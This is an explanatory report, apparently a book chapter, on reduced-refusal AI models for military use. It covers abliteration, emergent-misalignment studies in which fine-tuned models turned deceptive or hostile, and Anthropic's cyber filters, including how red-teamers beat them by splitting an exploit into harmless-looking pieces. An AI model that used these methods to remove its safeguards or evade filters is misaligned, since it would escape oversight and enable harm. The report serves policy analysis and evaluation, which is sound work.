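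### Editing out the signal

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Requests the model is about to refuse tend to shift those numbers in a common direction. Researchers found in 2024 that they could locate this direction in open-weight chat models and alter the weights so that the layers could no longer shift the numbers that way. Practitioners call this abliteration, and many of the "uncensored" models that hobbyists share online were made this way.

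Editing requires access to the model's weights but no collection of good answers to train on, so it is the easiest method for a customer to use alone. It does not give the model new knowledge. A model that never learned the range of a particular missile will still not know it after the edit, but it will be less likely to refuse the question.

Weakening the signal does not always produce an answer. In experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that suppressing the signal often turned open refusals into deflections.

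EdgeRunner AI tested editing on EdgeRunner 20B, its military model with 20 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and published the results in March 2026. The researchers made versions with increasingly strong edits and gave each one the veterans' questions, ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests. The table lists some of these versions, from the lightest edit to the strongest. The losses are relative, so a 2% loss means that a model that answered 50 questions correctly before editing answers 49 correctly afterward.

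| Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks, average change | General tasks, average change | TruthfulQA, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – | – |
| 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% | −6.9% |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −10.7% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 92.8% | −21.7% | −7.7% | −21.0% |
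| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

Raising the answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5% reduced military accuracy only slightly. Raising it another 24 points caused a further loss six times as large. Still stronger edits lowered the answer rate, along with the military and general averages. On a test of following simple instructions, however, even the most heavily edited versions scored at least as well as the unedited model.

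The loss of accuracy varied widely by subject. In the version that answered 93.1%, accuracy dropped by 28% on human resources and by 24% on the C-130 transport aircraft, but by only 4% on cybersecurity. Personnel questions give a model little reason to refuse, so human resources users lost the most accuracy for the least benefit. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases where the original model had been right and a heavily edited one was wrong. The edited model reasoned at the same length but made more mistakes, so a user would have had no obvious warning.

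Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often users ask the kind of question that provokes a refusal. If *h* is the share of such questions, *a* is the share of them that the model answers, and *l* is its relative loss of accuracy, then its correct answers are proportional to (1 − *l*)(1 − *h*(1 − *a*)), assuming it answers everything else. On EdgeRunner's figures, the 69.5% version gives more correct answers than the unedited model once *h* passes about 3%. The 93.1% version gives more than the 69.5% version only when *h* is above about 51%. Few military offices are likely to get that many such questions, though a bomb-disposal team might. This calculation also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal. For a medic checking a drug dose, a wrong answer may be much worse, because after a refusal the medic would at least check the manual.

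The loss in general performance varies between models. The EdgeRunner team also tested an edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that had already been published. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from about 42% before editing, but its performance on general tasks fell by 12.3%, more than twice the drop for EdgeRunner 20B at a similar answer rate. On a set of very hard science questions, its performance fell by 27.8%.

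Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far an edit has disturbed a model, did not reveal this. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token by averaging log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is one model's probability for a token and *q* is the other's, and it is zero when the two agree exactly. The edited Gemma scored 0.10 on the sample requests used for the edit. A version of EdgeRunner 20B had a similar score, 0.11, but had lost only 0.4% on general tasks. A low divergence reported by a supplier is therefore weak evidence that the edited model is still accurate on the customer's own work.

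The EdgeRunner team advises that military models keep many safety behaviours and lose only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, but its edit was also less selective than that. As the edits got stronger, the model refused fewer of the harmful requests in a general, non-military set. It refused about 95% of them with almost no editing, 57% in the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, and 10% in the version that answered 93.1%.

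### Training without refusals from the start

FitzGerald and his co-authors regard editing as a stopgap and conclude that developers should design military models "from the ground up". They mean redoing the whole second phase of training without safety data, and perhaps an intermediate phase before it. They do not insist on repeating the first phase, which uses most of the text and computing power. On that reading, the proposal is close to a helpful-only model with military examples added.

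The reasoning is plausible. A model that never learned to refuse has no refusals to remove, and the developer can improve its military knowledge in the same training runs. But the paper reports no such model, so it has no accuracy figures to compare with the losses from editing. EdgeRunner AI sells military models, and an army persuaded by this conclusion would need a supplier like EdgeRunner.

Some of the company's own results suggest that starting from a model that refuses less may bring most of the benefit without editing the model. The parent of EdgeRunner 20B, gpt-oss-20b, refused unusually often. EdgeRunner Medium, a fine-tuned version of the French company Mistral's Small 3.2, answered 63.7%, and the paper mentions no editing of it. DeepSeek R1 did slightly better without any military fine-tuning, though a Chinese model would raise other objections at the Pentagon.

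In practice, only suppliers, specialist contractors and a few governments have the suitable starting model, data and computing power to follow the advice, and they would have to repeat the work whenever better starting models appeared. Using existing chatbots to write the training examples could also reintroduce refusals by accident. The new model would lack the safety behaviours that FitzGerald's team wants to preserve, so its developer would have to choose them and train them in. That choice would at least leave a written list of what the model should still decline, which an edited model might not have.

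### Do other behaviours change?

So far the drawback has been wrong answers. Reducing refusals may also make a model less truthful, more reckless or even hostile in work that has nothing to do with refusing.

The last column of the table shows results on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built on popular misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. EdgeRunner's model lost 6.9% on it after an edit so light that the military average did not fall, and 13.0% in the version that looked like the best compromise. The right choice is often the more sceptical one, so an edit that makes a model less inclined to say no might also make it readier to accept a false claim. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but the loss is consistent across the stronger edits.

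*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for side effects on a task that the unedited models never refused. It compared two open-weight models, one from Google and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, with versions edited by a single publisher. Each model received the same analysts' briefs on 60 Polish shares over 18 weeks and predicted whether each share would rise or fall the following week. The four models made 21,600 predictions. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. None of the models showed any forecasting skill, so the additional predictions of a rise had no basis in the evidence.

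The edited models also used fewer words of doubt when the task required them to criticise their own decisions. In Alibaba's model, such words fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words. The numerical confidence that the models reported rose in one family and fell slightly in the other, so editing did not consistently make them more confident. Fafuła is an independent researcher, the paper is a draft, and share tips are quite different from intelligence work. However, he had registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, and it held for both models. An analyst who reads "likely" or "possibly" in a machine-written assessment relies on those words to reflect the evidence, so the effect is worth testing on military material.

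A more alarming possibility is that retraining a model on a narrow task may change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing undisclosed security flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes praised violence or called for the eradication of humanity, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The team called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting results, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that it had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

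In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) apply the finding to the military, warning that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to avoid excessive refusals could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test that case. Their experiments used insecure code and reckless medical advice, and the results are more reassuring than the warning. The effect of insecure code reappeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the effect while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was meant to learn. But medical advice made all 12 models worse on the main test, and stopping early helped only if the model lost more of the skill.

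In other follow-up work, researchers found the effect in smaller models too, especially with data other than code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change as (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of the behaviour before retraining and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. The average score ranged from 0.001 for a recent Alibaba model to 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, which had also lost some general ability.

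Deception rose in every model, though only trivially in Alibaba's. The scale makes some of these rises look larger than they are, because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the test items. For example, one Google model scored 0.425, which would raise a starting rate of 60% to about 77%.

The figures for refusals matter more for a military version. Averaged over the 13 data sets, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 6.3 percentage points in either direction, even where other behaviour got much worse. A model can evidently develop broad misbehaviour and still refuse about as often as before. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a single model from Alibaba. Training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful replies to innocent questions, but had little effect on its results in a standard test of whether it complies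 with harmful requests. The paper also reports that retraining on good advice, supposedly a quick cure, had worked largely because the good answers were longer than the bad ones. The broad misbehaviour is real but fragile, and its size in one experiment is little help in predicting its size in another.

The helpful-only GPT-4o had no training in refusal, yet its bad replies were confined to a few narrow areas of the test. This suggests that a model can also lack refusal training without being broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o became misaligned when they fine-tuned it on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, but not when they used correct advice on the same subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

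A deliberate military version would therefore differ from the experiments mainly in the quality of its answers. A competent developer would pair a question about mines with a correct answer from doctrine, which resembles the harmless half of Wang's experiment. The danger would come from careless examples. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also the kind a hurried reviewer would miss. Some legitimate military tasks pose a problem even when the answers are correct, because an example of a deceptive radio message or a working software exploit looks much like the data that caused misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list several competing explanations for the effect, including that models respond to the intent implied by their training data. If that is right, openly stating the military purpose should reduce the risk, but the other explanations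 don't give the same reason to expect this.

Starting from a helpful-only model seems to make little difference to how misaligned a model becomes under supervised fine-tuning. Wang's team found that helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned after training on bad advice. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A military customer that further trains a helpful-only model against a badly designed score would be taking the greater risk.

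Training a new model from scratch would not prevent broad misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose initial training text differed, including one with extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became broadly misaligned after narrow retraining on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. In Wang's experiments, training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused, but Rao's result is a reason to check that such a repair lasts.

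There is therefore little evidence that training a model to answer lawful questions about weapons will make it act against its users, but better evidence that editing out refusals makes a model somewhat less truthful and less likely to express doubt. None of these experiments trained a model solely to give correct answers to legitimate military questions and then measured how it behaved in other contexts. A supplier could run this test on its own product before delivery, comparing the trained model with the version from before the change.

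## What changes when only the filters and access rules are lifted?

A supplier can also loosen the restrictions on a model without editing its weights, by changing the filters around it and the rules on who may use which version. Because the model itself stays the same, this avoids the loss of accuracy that editing causes, but it cannot remove anything the model learned in safety training.

The best documented example is civilian. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra filters, mainly for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, with some of those filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report issued with the release, confirms that both have the same weights.

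### What the filter receives and what it does

Fable's cyber filter has two stages. The first is a probe, like the ones Cao and colleagues used to detect harmful requests. It reads the model's internal numbers as the model processes a conversation, whereas the invented filter in the mine example scored the text of a request. Probes need little computing power, so Anthropic can run this one on all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

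To train the second stage, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited cyber exchanges, then added variants that imitate jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards) and attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because those enable the most widespread abuse. The filter therefore judges a conversation as it develops. In one test, the model had to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for part of the Chrome browser. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model can do a fair amount before anything stops it.

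Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are prohibited uses. Exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) are "high-risk dual use", because criminals and professionals use the same techniques. Scanning public systems is low-risk dual use, and fixing known flaws or analysing logs is benign. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to block the first two categories and accepted that they would also block much of the third. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who authorised the work, and a filter cannot establish either from the conversation.

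In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The programming interface that businesses use blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have it rerouted. A filter can also let the reply through and only record a score for someone to review later, as the monitoring program on Claude Gov does.

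Rerouting complicates any count of refusals, because an auditor could record a request as answered when a weaker model had answered it. The two models can differ greatly in ability. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts in a Firefox browser test, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The Firefox result suggests that it sometimes can, though far less often than Mythos 5.

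### Moving the threshold

Suppose a public service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 200 are real attempts at misuse. With the threshold at 0.80, the filter stops 180 of the 200 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 99,800, or 499 requests. The supplier then lowers the threshold to 0.50. The filter now stops 196 attempts but wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless requests, or 2,994. Missed attempts fall from 20 to 4, with about 156 more harmless requests blocked for each additional attempt stopped. The lower threshold isn't worthwhile if a missed attempt produces a clumsy scam email, but it probably is if a missed attempt helps someone shut down a power grid.

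Anthropic deliberately set its filters to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A military cyber unit would benefit much less from raising the filter's threshold. Say the unit sends 1,000 requests, all authorised, and 400 resemble attacks because it tests its own networks by attacking them. If the filter treats those 400 like real misuse and the other 600 like any harmless request, it blocks 410 requests at a threshold of 0.50 and still blocks 363 at 0.80. The 400 requests look like attacks, so most of them score above both thresholds. To serve this customer, the supplier has to switch the filter off or train one that allows such requests.

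### Published error rates

The laboratories' figures cover missed misuse better than wrongly blocked work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported that the cyber filter caught essentially every harmful example in the company's own test set. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker extracted useful information for only two, both dual-use.

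Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's filters. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. The testers split the job into pieces that looked educational or defensive, and never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the filter blocked them. Anthropic expects weaker models to achieve similar results without Fable's help, which would make these breaches minor. They still show that any filter that judges conversations separately can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

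Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is the most general figure on wrongly blocked work, but it includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and it averages over users who mostly never mention security. A security team could lose most of its sessions even with an overall average that low. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complaining that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

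The biology filters had been stricter still, and at launch they caught most requests on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. That implies many unnecessary interruptions in the first two months, but it does not show what share of legitimate questions the filters had caught. A military medical service would need to know that share for its own staff's questions before it could judge whether the public version was usable.

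### One set of weights, several configurations

The names Fable and Mythos suggest two configurations, but the launch announcement describes at least three.

| Safeguard | Fable 5, general public | Mythos 5, cyber defenders | Biology researchers (planned at launch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and trained refusals | Same | Same | Same |
| Cyber filters | On | Lifted | On |
| Biology and chemistry filters | On | Apparently on | Lifted |
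| Storage of requests and replies | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's announcement calls the third version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. The introduction to the system card for the 5.1 versions says that Mythos 5.1 relaxes "certain of those domain-specific safeguards" for vetted customers, but a page later the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. The second description probably refers to the set-up Anthropic used for its own tests. If a supplier's most careful public document can use one name for both set-ups, a contract that names only the model leaves the safeguards undefined.

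The arrangement continued with the 5.2 versions in November. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most apps send flagged cyber questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, and life scientists have a separate programme.

The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly uses Mythos too. Anthropic's launch announcement names no intelligence agency and says only that the company was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". If the press reports are right, one part of the Pentagon was using a new model from a supplier that the department had already designated a supply chain risk. That would not show that the agency had an unlocked model. It might have had the cyber defenders' version, with the biology filters still on, or something closer to Claude Gov.

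### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI now check who their customers are to decide which ones get looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and is open to individuals with a government identity document. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, normally for up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. It allows up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

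An approved customer's administrator turns on the looser safeguards for a particular workspace, a separate area within the company's account. Two colleagues in different workspaces can therefore get different answers from the same weights. If too many people join the higher tiers, every workspace in the organisation loses this access until the number comes down. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

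Government red teams can apply, but the programme would not suit every military purpose. All three tiers prohibit causing physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. A military cyber command might lawfully plan either. By contrast, Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026. The programme also leaves the filters for biology and other subjects in place.

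OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By the time of GPT-5.5, it had three levels. According to OpenAI, everyone got standard safeguards, verified defenders got "more precise" ones on the same model, and a few customers got GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive. OpenAI listed authorised penetration testing and exploit development among that model's uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers in August, with Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for more advanced and offensive work.

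The main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is in the weights. Infosecurity Magazine describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as trained for cybersecurity from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's most permissive option changes the model as well as the rules around it. A trade-press article, *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, reports a test that included authentication bypasses and privilege escalation (gaining powers the system did not grant). GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and about 2% in the Blue version, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%.

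These figures don't show how much of the difference came from training, because the Blue tier is for defensive work and presumably still blocks most such requests. But they show that a customer can pass an identity check and receive a version with looser safeguards, yet see almost no change in how often it refuses a particular kind of request. The term "vetted access" is no more precise than "unlocked" unless the supplier lists what each tier permits.

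In exchange for looser filters, Anthropic and OpenAI want to see more of what customers do. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to let it store their data, except organisations with a special exemption. It has restricted the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because people cannot yet review automated safety flags there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may likewise limit its permissive models where it cannot see how people use them. Claude Gov, by contrast, had looser filters and gave Anthropic less visibility.

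### Quick to change and invisible in the weights

A supplier can alter these controls within days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. At launch, the model had a safeguard against people using it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic's original description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said that users would not be told when the safeguard was active. The system would make the model less effective rather than block or reroute the request. It could do this, for example, by rewriting the prompt, shifting the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, its revised system card instead described a visible switch to an Opus model.

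The episode gives some support to the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could quietly weaken a model for chosen customers. Counting refusals would not detect this, because the model would still answer, only less well. However, Anthropic disclosed the method in its system card and used it on a service it ran itself, whereas the California court record indicates that it has no such access to models on Pentagon systems.

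Access rules can change even faster than filters. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though Anthropic admits that it also interrupts more routine coding and debugging. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic had built and deployed the new filter in under three weeks, and it doesn't mention a change to the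 weights in any of its accounts of the episode.

An inspector who computed a checksum (a short fingerprint of a computer file) for the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same result for both. The filters, thresholds and list of approved customers are separate from the weights. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters at the government's request, and those adjustments wouldn't change Gemini's weights either. Proving which filters are running is a different technical problem.

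A supplier can quickly and easily restore a lifted filter, but only while it runs the servers. Even then, it cannot take back answers that users have already received.

### The refusals that remain

Anthropic has measured what Fable 5.1 does with its production filters off. The company sent it harmful requests in seven languages from 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs and targeted violence. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the replies were harmless, a category that includes safe redirections as well as refusals. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app raised the figure to 99.53%, which cut the share of harmful replies by a factor of about eleven. A government customer that writes its own system prompt would lose that protection unless it copied the relevant parts.

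On the same settings, without filters or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a companion test. Anthropic wrote those requests for the general public and decided which ones counted as harmless, so the result may not show that the model would do what the Pentagon wants. A soldier's question about placing a demolition charge could easily count as harmful under a public usage policy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results on the veterans' questions were consistent with this.

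In cybersecurity, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 with its filters off produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, even though its safety training was intact. At least in a test environment, that training did almost nothing to stop the model from writing exploits, and Fable 5.1 relies mainly on its filters to prevent this. Anthropic warns approved security teams that the model may still refuse some requests and that the remaining filters may block some.

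Lifting the filters helps some users much more than others. A penetration tester who moves from Fable to Mythos gets a model that can do most of the job. An infantry officer with questions about explosives might notice little change, because the refusals are probably trained into the model's weights.

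## How are reduced-refusal models tested?

The simplest way to test a reduced-refusal model is to send it requests that other models decline and count how many it answers. The most detailed public count for military work is the one EdgeRunner AI published in March 2026. Much of what outsiders know about military refusals comes from it.

### Counting refusals

A 20-year Special Forces veteran was the main writer of the 221 questions. Other US Army veterans helped, and none of them used AI. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted questions that soldiers often ask but that current models were likely to refuse. The company keeps the questions private for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

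Because 221 questions is a small set, the team had language models write two larger ones. For the first, it asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for legitimate questions in 62 categories, such as drone swarm coordination. The team then removed near-duplicates and requests about illegal activities, which left 1,047 questions. For the second, three other models wrote variations on the veterans' questions and scored the results, and the team kept the best 1,500. No military expert reviewed either set.

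A program sorts the replies in two steps. It first searches each reply for set phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable", and counts a reply with none of them as an answer. If it finds one, a second language model, the judge, classifies the reply as a refusal, a deflection or a lack of information. Blank replies are a separate category. The team also tried using the judge alone, but it often classed full answers as refusals, typically because the content had triggered the judge's own safety training.

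The table shows 11 of the 34 models, with all figures in per cent. The first five columns of figures are for the veterans' questions, and the last two give the share answered in the synthetic sets.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Lacked information | Blank | Answered, 1,047 set | Answered, 1,500 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 67.1 | 86.7 |
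| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 0.3 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 65.1 |
| Command R+ | 17.5 | 1.7 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 69.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
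| EdgeRunner 20B, edited | 69.5 | 1.5 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 2.1 | 33.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 85.9 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 0.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 22.1 |

The last three models in the table are EdgeRunner's own, and the other eight are among the 31 public ones.

These scores date from early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of models, but nobody appears to have published those models' results on the veterans' questions. Newer models do not necessarily refuse less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 87.3% of the questions, and the later GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%.

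A model's rank also depends on who wrote the questions. Grok 4.1 Fast answered more than three times as many of the veterans' questions as Command R+, but only a quarter as many in the set of 1,047. Across all the models, scores on the veterans' questions had correlations above 0.9 with scores on the 1,500 variations for most categories. Their correlations with scores on the set of 1,047 were 0.6 or higher, except for replies that lacked information, where the correlation was 0.30. A supplier that could choose the question set could therefore pick the one on which its model scored best.

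### Blank replies

A trained refusal consists of words, so an empty reply suggests that a separate program blocked the request before it reached the model or discarded the output afterwards. Empty replies were most common from Anthropic's models and from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 30B, which ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, and this pattern fits that explanation.

But the inference can be wrong in two ways. EdgeRunner's edited model left 1.0% of the 1,047 synthetic questions blank, although it ran on the company's own set-up, presumably with no filter. Some blanks probably have more ordinary causes, such as a software fault or a reply that hit its length limit. A filter can also return a standard message instead of a blank, and EdgeRunner's program would count that message as a refusal by the model.

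Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found signs of such messages in biology. They put questions on protein design to 19 models, and 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under a single reason code. The researchers interpret these refusals as coming from a small set of standard templates rather than from the model reasoning about each case. They also tried different system prompts on a sample of 36 questions. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that ignored the system prompt would produce that stability, but very firm safety training might too, so this evidence suggests a filter without proving there is one.

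### How far to trust the scores

EdgeRunner's published deflection rates are probably too low, because its program counts a vague reply as an answer if it contains none of the set phrases.

The choice of judge seems to matter little. When FitzGerald and colleagues gave the same replies to three different judge models, each pair agreed between 98.6% and 99.4% of the time. But judges can agree and still be wrong, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. The team checked results by hand while developing the method but has not measured the judge against replies labelled by people, which it leaves to future work.

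More seriously, the program does not check whether an answer is right. Many of the 1,047 questions have no right answer, because gpt-oss-120b made up terms or left out essential details. One question asks for the known vulnerabilities of "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" without naming the carrier. The best reply would ask which ship the user meant. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, replied that it lacked the necessary information in 12.1% of cases. EdgeRunner's edited model did so in 0.0% and answered 76.0%, so it must have made up some of its answers, which this measure counts in its favour.

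EdgeRunner AI also has a product to sell, and its edited model had the highest answer rate on the veterans' questions, 2.8 percentage points above DeepSeek R1. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true rate for questions of that kind is probably within about two standard errors of the measured one. The edited model refused 29.0% of 221 questions, so the standard error is 3.1 points and the range is roughly 23% to 35%. The margins on the answer rates are about as wide, so the edited model's lead over DeepSeek R1 could easily be luck. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, but the published totals don't allow it. The edited model's lead over its unedited version, 69.5% against 3.0%, is far too large to be chance.

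The published rates are evidently averages over several runs, because some are as low as 0.2%, which is less than one question in 221. Repeating the questions evens out the randomness in a model's wording, but it does not reduce the margin of error that comes from having only 221 different questions. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

A perfect score would also leave some doubt. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that answered all 221 questions could still refuse up to 1.4% of similar ones. To show a rate below 0.1%, a supplier would need about 3,000 questions with no refusals.

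Because the veterans picked questions likely to cause trouble, 29.0% is also a poor guide to how often the model would refuse in ordinary use. To measure that, someone would need access to records of real use and would have to sample requests from them at random.

### Requests that a model should still refuse

Suppose a tester sends two models the same 200 requests. Of these, 180 are lawful and 20 are plainly unlawful, such as an order to plan the killing of prisoners.

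| | Lawful requests refused (of 180) | Unlawful requests refused (of 20) | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| Model B | 20 | 0 | 10% |

Model A does exactly what a law-abiding army would want, while Model B obstructs legitimate work and helps with every crime. Under a contract that specified only a maximum refusal rate, the two would count as equally good, and a model that refused nothing would count as better than either.

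A two-sided test avoids this by scoring both groups. One common score is Youden's J, the share of bad requests a model refuses minus the share of good requests it refuses. Model A scores 1 and Model B scores −0.11. A model that refuses every request or no requests scores 0.

Weidener and colleagues built their biology test on this principle. It has 47 groups of three prompts. Each group sets the same kind of protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Because the task is the same, a model that refuses the third prompt but not the first is probably reacting to the biological risk. The test also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

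*RefusalBench*, the online score table that the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, maintains, includes real models much like the invented pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8% of the prompts in the three-prompt groups, and Qwen3 Next 80B, an Alibaba model, refused 5%. Both refused very few of the harmless prompts, but the scores imply that Gemini refused about 96% of the clearly dangerous ones and Qwen only about 48%. A supplier's models can also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 77%, and Opus 4.8 refused 57%, though some of the judges for Opus 4.8 were different.

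The result depends heavily on which requests the tester decides a model should refuse. The online table calculates J from the 15 clearly dangerous prompts and gives Grok 4.20 a score of 0.97. The paper gives the same model 0.787, which matches the difference between its refusal rates for the riskiest prompts in the groups and for the harmless ones. Using the riskiest group prompts instead would cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.92 to about 0.13, because it answered most of them. It might have been right to answer. One of those prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote, and a military medical laboratory would have good reason to ask for it.

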